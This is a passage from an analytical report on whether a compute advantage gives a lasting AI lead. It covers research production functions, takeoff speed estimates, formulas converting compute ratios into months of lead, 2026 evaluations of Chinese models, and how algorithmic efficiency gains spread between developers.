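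Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a takeoff would raise it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because a lab with unlimited superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the bad ones early and optimise every part of its software. This argument rests on judgement and conversations with researchers, not on measurements.

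The more substantial reply is that labs need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, which is the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply in ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because the labs were hiring quickly over the same period and the extra staff could have made up part of the loss.

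Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. Limited compute would then do little to slow the early stages of a takeoff but could stop it later. Davidson puts the chance that effective compute rises 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware at 10 to 40 percent. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a milder outcome, more than three years of progress in less than one, at about 60 percent. Even on these views chips stay valuable, because a lab that runs no experiments makes no progress at any σ up to 1.

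### The AI 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI increases a lab's research talent a thousandfold and every AI researcher is as good as the best humans. In that case, progress speeds up only 25-fold. The group concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would matter little compared with America's advantage in chips.

The 25-fold figure is near the upper end of the range that Davidson defends, though it sounds low. In the table above, a thousandfold rise in labour gives a 10-fold speed-up at a σ of 0.83 and a 32-fold speed-up at 1. If progress followed a single power law up to that point, the exponent would be 0.47, and two to four times the talent would give 1.4 to 1.9 times the progress. That is much smaller than a fivefold compute advantage, but still noticeable. The exponent is probably a little high, because part of the 25-fold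 gain comes from better researchers rather than more of them.

The group also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company that spends its money well puts more into the inputs that matter more. But much of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so the ratio overstates how much its research depends on chips.

The table shows Dean's forecast of how a leading company in this position, modelled on OpenAI, would divide all its compute.

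| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

In Dean's forecast, the share of the company's compute that runs AI researchers levels off at 6 percent, because he thinks additional copies would only wait to run experiments. By late 2027 the company has about 15 million H100 equivalents, of which about 900,000 run 600,000 AI researchers and more than 5 million run their experiments. On this forecast, extra chips help a leader more when they run experiments than when they run more AI researchers.

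Dean calls the split a best guess, and its starting point of 4 percent of total compute for experiments looks too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which leaves far more for experiments. Some of the gap arises because Dean counts work on unreleased models as training. Dean's forecast of the world's chip supply has been more accurate. It predicted 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the large designers had sold about 20 million.

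### Whom a tight bottleneck favours

If two developers have equally good algorithms but one has ten times the chips in every use, the leader runs ten times the copies and ten times the experiments, so its F is ten times as large at any σ. The parallelisation penalty reduces this advantage to between 2.5 and 5 times the progress for the two exponents used earlier.

The elasticity matters when the follower makes up for having fewer chips with better algorithms. Suppose its models are ten times as efficient to run, so it has as many copies as the leader but still only a tenth of the experiment compute. With equal weights, and before the parallelisation penalty, the two sides compare as follows.

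| σ | Follower's models 10 times as efficient | Follower's models 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Leader's research effort 5.5 times as large | Leader's 5.0 times as large |
| 0.83 | Leader's 3.6 times as large | Leader's 1.7 times as large |
| 1.00 | Leader's 3.2 times as large | Equal |
| 2.58 | Leader's 2.2 times as large | Follower's 3.5 times as large |

When compute is a tight bottleneck on research, the follower's extra copies have too little to work with, and even a hundredfold advantage in efficiency barely reduces the lead. When the bottleneck is loose, the copies can find ways around the shortage, and the side with better algorithms can win with fewer chips. A loose bottleneck also makes a software-driven takeoff faster, so expecting a very fast one is in tension with being confident that chips alone will decide who wins.

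The table assumes that efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to run copies but not experiments. If experiments also need ten times less compute, as Davidson argues, a follower with a tenfold advantage in algorithms matches the leader in every row. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, more efficient algorithms do not help, because the frontier moves up with them. But a leader's extra chips then help less too. A company that has ten times its rival's chips and trains models ten times the size can run larger near-frontier experiments, but no more of them. It would have to train smaller models to run more.

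### What tests of AI researchers found in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI uses scarce experiment compute, which forecasters had long had to guess. It set eight research problems, such as choosing the training data for a small model, and gave each participant 40 hours on a single H100. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each problem was the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that takes the baseline expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

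The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before then, it had taken 14 months to double.

In the production function, such a multiplier acts like extra experiment compute. It could help a follower, but only one whose models are as good as the leader's. On the recent trend, a developer whose models are six months behind needs about four times as much experiment time for the same result, which would add to the disadvantage of having fewer chips instead of offsetting it.

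Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether thinking can replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 reason longer between trials, and it became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, but total cost rose by 53 percent. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be zero. Models are also getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which would let them skip some trials. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

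The tests favour AI in several ways. The problems fit on one chip and can be scored quickly and clearly, and the models did not have to choose which ones were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models also had one chip for many hours, which allows more rounds of learning than many chips for one hour, so the multiplier may not carry over to a lab with a million chips. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to the speed of reaching them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

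The models also did not invent anything. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human submissions had no inventions either, so the problems may not have required any.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly. In a trial described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models tried to match a recent training method they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. Failing to rediscover one method does not rule out other inventions, but it is not obvious that more chips would have helped. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*,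 which draws on two case studies, likewise finds that agents do well mainly where success is easy to check. So for now, extra copies of a model add to the tuning and recombining of known methods more reliably than they produce new ideas.

How much this matters for a takeoff depends on how much of the research AI takes over. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point rise on a general index of AI capability made research at least 15 percent more productive. Reported gains suggest that the figure is about 9 percent and rising. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their faster trend in experiment design to that model, the threshold came within reach, provided that AI ran all the research. If people still accounted for a third of research spending and experiments for more than about 30 percent, progress would not keep accelerating on its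 own.

By published estimates, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model at the leading labs, and most research compute goes to experiments. Those estimates mostly describe 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

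## Turning a compute ratio into a lead measured in months

The length of a compute lead in months depends on how fast the follower's compute grows. A follower that has a quarter of the leader's compute and quadruples it every year will reach the leader's current level in one year. If its compute grows more slowly, it will take longer.

### The conversion formula

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years the follower has g^t times what it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^t equals R. Solving for t gives the time-equivalent lead:

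lead in years = ln R ÷ ln g

Leading developers' physical compute has grown about fourfold a year. If a follower matches that pace and its algorithms do not improve, g is 4, and a tenfold compute ratio is a lead of about 20 months. If its algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, g is 12, and the same ratio is a lead of about 11 months. A twofold ratio is a lead of 6 months at the slower pace and about 3 at the faster one.

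Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time. If g is 12, a leader that goes from 10 to 20 times the follower's compute extends its lead by a little over three months, the same as it gained by going from parity to double.

The calculation treats chips as the only difference between the two sides. If the leader's methods are also twice as efficient, the lead grows by those same three months. It also assumes that both sides use the same share of their compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. With those shares, a tenfold ratio in research compute becomes a ratio of only 4.2 between the final runs, which is worth 7 months instead of 11. The follower runs fewer experiments as a result, so its algorithms may improve more slowly later.

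Finally, the formula holds the ratio constant. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g_L a year and the follower's by g_F, the ratio after t years is R × (g_L ÷ g_F)^t. Some evidence suggests that the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute will grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Suppose the leader's stock of chips grows fourfold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, while both get a threefold annual gain from algorithms. A ratio of 10 then rises to 16 after a year, and the lead grows from about 14 months to more than 16.

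### How a takeoff changes the lead

A takeoff raises g. The table shows the lead in months for several growth rates. The last column gives the ratio in effective compute that corresponds to a six-month lead.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from a 2-fold ratio | Lead from a 5-fold ratio | Lead from a 10-fold ratio | Ratio behind a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6.0 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 2 |
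| 12-fold | 3.3 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| 100-fold | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 100,000-fold | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 316 |

The last row is close to the case that Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance. A tenfold ratio would then give a lead of about ten weeks, compared with 11 months at a g of 12. The follower would be equally far behind in capability in both cases, because it would still have a tenth of the leader's effective compute. The lag would be shorter because each month would bring more progress. Effective compute rises by 23 percent a month at 12-fold annual growth, and by a factor of 2.6 a month at 100,000-fold annual growth.

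Whether the lead shrinks to ten weeks depends on what makes the follower speed up. If new methods leak quickly, the follower accelerates at about the same time as the leader, so the compute ratio stays the same and the lead in months shrinks. But a developer might accelerate only once its own models are good enough to do the research. The follower would then repeat the leader's path some months later, and the lead in months would stay the same while the gap in capability widened. For example, with a tenfold ratio and a g of 12 when the leader's takeoff begins, the follower reaches the same starting point 11 months later. If the leader has sustained 100,000-fold annual growth until then, it has roughly 40,000 times the follower's effective compute.

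The lead in months can also grow if more chips make algorithms improve faster. Under the harsher parallelisation penalty in the previous section, ten times the compute brought 2.5 times the progress. Suppose nothing leaks and both sides' chips grow fourfold a year. In a year, the leader's algorithms become three times as efficient and the follower's only 1.55 times. Counting both chips and algorithms, the leader's advantage rises from tenfold to nineteenfold, and the lead goes from 15 months to more than 19. Leaks would undo most of this, so how long a compute lead lasts depends heavily on keeping methods secret.

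### Published estimates of the lead

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind through 2028. Anthropic gives a US lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028, assuming that the United States closes gaps in its export controls and stops distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times China's compute under tighter controls.

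Solving the formula for g shows how fast the follower must be growing for each estimate to hold.

| Source | Compute ratio | Lead | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 12–24 months | 3.2- to 10-fold |
| AI Futures Project | 1.5–2 | 3–6 months | 4- to 5-fold |
| Anthropic, for 2028 | 11 | 12–24 months | 3.3- to 11-fold |

The AI Futures Project's estimate is shorter mainly because it compares the compute of a pooled Chinese project with that of one American company, while Alexander and Anthropic compare whole countries. If the AI Futures Project had used its own fivefold national compute ratio with the same growth rates, its estimate would have been about a year.

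Alexander's estimate of two years is right only if the follower gains almost nothing from better algorithms, because it implies growth of 3.2-fold a year, which is roughly what chips alone provide. But Alexander also argues that most advances spread quickly from one country to the other or are stolen, which points to the lower end of the range. The model generation is also an imprecise unit. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 but used only about three times as much training compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

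Anthropic does not explain how it got its range, but the same reasoning applies. With 11 times the compute, a 24-month lead requires China's effective compute to grow no faster than the world's chip supply has been growing. A 12-month lead is possible even if China keeps up in algorithms. So the upper half of Anthropic's range depends less on the number of chips than on how well American companies can keep their methods and their models' outputs from reaching China.

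The AI Futures Project also expects the lag to last through a takeoff in which research speeds up 25-fold. If both sides sped up together at that rate, a twofold compute ratio would give a lead of about nine days. A lag of three to six months therefore implies that China speeds up later than the United States. It would also mean a very large gap in capability, because three months at 25 times the normal pace equals about six years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

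Alexander quotes projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute America and China would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and 1.7 times as much if Nvidia could sell China advanced chips. These ratios cover only new chips, and each country's total compute would take time to reflect them. If the totals did reach the same ratios, the leads at a g of 12 would be about 17, 11 and 3 months. Compared with the 11-month case, allowing the sales would shorten the lead by more than ending smuggling would lengthen it.

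### What tests of released models find

Tests of existing models measure how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The formula gives the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and the two figures agree only while progress is steady.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, every top-scoring model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Release dates explain part of that range, because the measured lag grows by a month for every month that the follower releases nothing better. Alibaba reached a score of about 145 in July 2025, and no Chinese model in the data had clearly beaten it by December, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. The scores are also uncertain by about three points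 either way, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the lag calculated for any one model could be wrong by nearly three months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It assumed that a model's chance of success depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit results covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because the agency chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

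The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, a lag of four months.

A month later the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Until then American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but Kimi beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end web development. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

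Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. A single figure for the lag does not show these differences. These tests also did not measure the abilities that matter most in a takeoff, such as choosing and running experiments.

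Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and ranked fourth in the world on an index of ten benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But by late November, Ahmed (2026) had reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than the measured one.

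### Why a percentage gap is not a time lead

News reports often express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6 percent worse than American ones in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the figure at about 3 percent by October.

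The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96, so DeepSeek's score was 6 percent lower. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent, so DeepSeek's score was 44 percent lower. The science questions had become too easy to separate the two models. Across all the tests, CAISI's ability scores imply that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

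Even on a good scale, converting a gap into months requires a growth rate. On the Epoch index, the best score rises by 14 points a year with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year without them. A gap of 7 points equals 6 months at the first rate and 14 months at the second. The index's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, so if a follower stayed the same number of points behind, its lag in months would have fallen by almost half.

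The conversion is rough even with good data. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months. Progress may have been faster than the trend this year, or the irregular timing of releases may have made the two averages inconsistent.

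A single release can also greatly change a score gap. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published its weights. No country's stock of chips changed by anywhere near that proportion.

### Predicted and observed gaps

The table applies the formula to compute ratios between the United States and China, and between companies.

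| Ratio | Predicted lead, g = 12 | Predicted lead, g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, a leading American lab against a Chinese one (Parrack) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 5.4, national compute by access | 8 months | 15 months |
| 7, national compute by location | 9 months | 17 months |
| Over 10, Anthropic against MiniMax and Z.ai combined | Over 11 months | Over 20 months |

The last ratio comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the companies' compute spending in one year. The gap for OpenAI was even wider.

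Epoch AI's average of seven months and CAISI's estimates of six and eight months fit the upper rows of the middle column. They don't fit the right-hand column, so Chinese developers have gained from better algorithms as well as from more chips. The match is weak support for the formula, because plausible values of R and g produce anything from 6 to 20 months, which makes the formula hard to refute.

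The comparison between companies is a stricter test of the formula, which predicts too large a lead. Z.ai has less compute than Z.ai and MiniMax combined, so it should trail Anthropic by well over 11 months, but CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind the American frontier. At a g of 12, a six-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only 3.5 in effective compute, so Z.ai has made up at least two thirds of its disadvantage by other means. The most likely explanations are distillation, more efficient methods and rented chips.

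Some of these routes depend on the leader, so the observed gap is a limited guide to the future. In the formula, g is the follower's own growth rate. But in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied mostly on its own resources would keep its growth rate and catch up, but one that relied on copying would also slow down, because it would have less to copy, and could stay behind for much longer than today's seven months suggest.

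## Whether more efficient algorithms shrink the leader's advantage

A follower can reach the leader's present level without buying more chips if the compute needed for that level keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two examples. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper chips account for part of these drops, and better algorithms account for the rest.

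If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can match today's best model in about two years on the chips it already has. If they cut it twentyfold a year, the follower needs nine months. Chip controls cannot stop a rival's engineers from getting more out of the chips they own, so on this view the controls delay each capability but do not prevent it.

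### How fast the requirement falls

Published estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Their data cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*,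 puts the gain at 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.

The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks, finds the first model that reached it, and measures how quickly later models reached it with less training compute. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year across score levels, and at a weighted average of about 60-fold. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat the company's older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year.

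This method captures everything that helps a developer catch up, including later training stages and learning from a stronger model's outputs. It also captures score gains that don't reflect progress in training, since newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks and reasoning models score higher by computing for longer each time someone uses them. The rates for single score levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the post's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post took the variation across score levels as a sign that the method is unreliable, but agreed that threefold is too low for catching up.

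The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would take to reach the leader's present level if it added no chips.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 59 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
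| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 7 months |

Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold yearly fall measures the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train one, so it does not belong in this table. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge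 a premium for a new capability before competitors drive the price down.

AI prices fall because of cheaper chips and thinner profits as well as better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Its estimate for algorithms alone was about threefold a year, based only on open models to limit the effect of competition, and with the fall in hardware prices removed.

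How fast prices fall also depends on what the buyer is paying for. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. A follower that needs its models to finish long research tasks may therefore gain much less from falling prices than the 13-fold figure suggests.

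A threefold yearly gain in training efficiency is a reasonable estimate for pretraining methods, but something like 10- to 20-fold is more plausible for catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. The faster rate also fits Z.ai's six-month lag. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, and its stock of chips grows fourfold a year and its catch-up efficiency 20-fold, it reaches the leader's level in about six months. The 20-fold rate already includes the gains from copying, however.

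### Access and performance

A fall in the compute requirement has two effects in Pilz and colleagues' model. The price of hardware determines how many operations an actor can buy, and the algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms get more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Every actor also gets more performance for the money it already spends (the performance effect). The objection to a lasting lead is based only on the access effect.

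The table gives an example with three developers whose stocks of chips never change. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and everyone learns of the improvements immediately. The figures show effective compute in arbitrary units, and a new capability requires 240 units.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Small actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 | 27 |
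| 5 | 24,300 | 2,430 | 243 |

The leader has the capability after one year, the follower after three and the small actor after five. But when the follower gets there, the leader is at 2,700 and still has ten times as much effective compute. If the leader has L chips, the follower has F and both have algorithms of efficiency A, the ratio is:

(L × A) ÷ (F × A) = L ÷ F

An efficiency gain that all developers share does not shrink the leader's advantage, however large the gain is. The economist Alex Tabarrok applied the same reasoning to business in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). He argued that free open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own costs at any given level of capability are falling too.

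Efficiency gains cancel out only if both sides can use them, and some catch-up gains help only the follower. A leader has no stronger model to learn from and no proof that the next level is reachable. Suppose efficiency improves 20-fold a year for capability levels that someone has already reached and threefold for new ones. The follower then closes a tenfold gap at a rate of 6.7-fold a year and would draw level in about 15 months if this continued. But it has less to copy as it approaches the frontier, so its efficiency gains slow towards threefold a year. Catch-up gains of this kind can therefore bring a follower close to the leader but not past it.

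### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gains in algorithmic efficiency may differ between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues measured for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern model, undid improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

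Gundlach and colleagues then compared model designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, can process a whole passage at once. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level, so its advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated these trends to the amount of compute developers used in 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency.

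A second change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Including smaller improvements, the total explained gain was 3,360-fold. The two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute used supplied 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, about a million times fewer than the 2023 level, the decade of progress might have produced only a 20-fold gain.

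This changes how much the follower gains by waiting, but not how many chips it lacks. If both sides train transformers and one has a tenth of the compute, it still needs ten times as much to match the other. Over the 11 years, gains from algorithms were about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier and about 1.3-fold a year for the developer that stayed at 10^16 operations. Interpolating smoothly between the two gives about 1.9-fold a year for a follower with a tenth of the frontier's compute. So the effect is large for a hobbyist or a small laboratory and slight for a rival country that has a fifth or a tenth of the frontier's compute.

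The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and they are sensitive to how well LSTMs could have scaled with more research effort. The study also left out reasoning training and did no experiments on data. But it does show that past rates of efficiency growth are a poor guide to future ones. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

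### Diminishing returns at the top

A shared efficiency gain helps the follower more if the leader has little left to improve. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute now barely improves it. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. The leader stops at the ceiling, while the access effect brings everyone else up to it. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands is no more useful if it also understands rare words.

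Even without a ceiling, each further gain in accuracy takes more compute. Suppose ten times the compute halves a model's error rate, and a leader with ten times the follower's compute errs on 10 percent of steps while the follower errs on 20 percent. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency for both, the rates fall to 1.25 and 2.5 percent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.25. The two models are then nearly equal on single questions, but if a job takes 100 steps and any error ruins it, the leader's model completes 28 percent of such jobs and the follower's 8 percent. Even a small edge can also be worth a great deal in contests such as financial trading or litigation, where the reward goes to whoever is better.

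The lead disappears on tasks that models have nearly mastered and persists on long or competitive ones. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this pattern, with a small gap on science questions and a wide one on rewriting programs. AI research is a long task, and the evidence does not suggest that current models have nearly mastered it. A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching harder.

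### Dangers with a fixed threshold

For some capabilities, it matters little how far ahead the leader is. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous even when a much better model exists elsewhere. If a developer first reaches such a capability with 100,000 chips, and the computing power needed to reach it falls threefold each year, a small group with 1,000 chips could train an equivalent model after a little over four years. If it falls 20-fold each year, the group could do so after about 18 months. Only the access effect matters in such cases, and a compute lead only delays the spread of the capability.

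The spread can be even faster because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few. If its developer publishes the weights, the group with 1,000 chips can run the model without training its own. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

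A leader can use its lead time to prepare defenses. For example, it might use its stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and its larger stock of chips lets it run more copies of those models. Pilz and colleagues consider this approach promising in computer security but doubtful in biology, where even an excellent protein model may not quickly find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model.

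The ability to automate AI research may also work like a threshold, since a follower that reaches it can begin its own takeoff. But unlike the owner of a weapon, the follower would still be competing with a leader that had started earlier and had more chips. The threshold argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that compute controls can contain a danger permanently than to the claim that compute gives a lasting lead.

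### What secrecy adds

A leader that keeps its more efficient methods secret gets better performance from its own computing power without reducing the amount a follower needs to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies.

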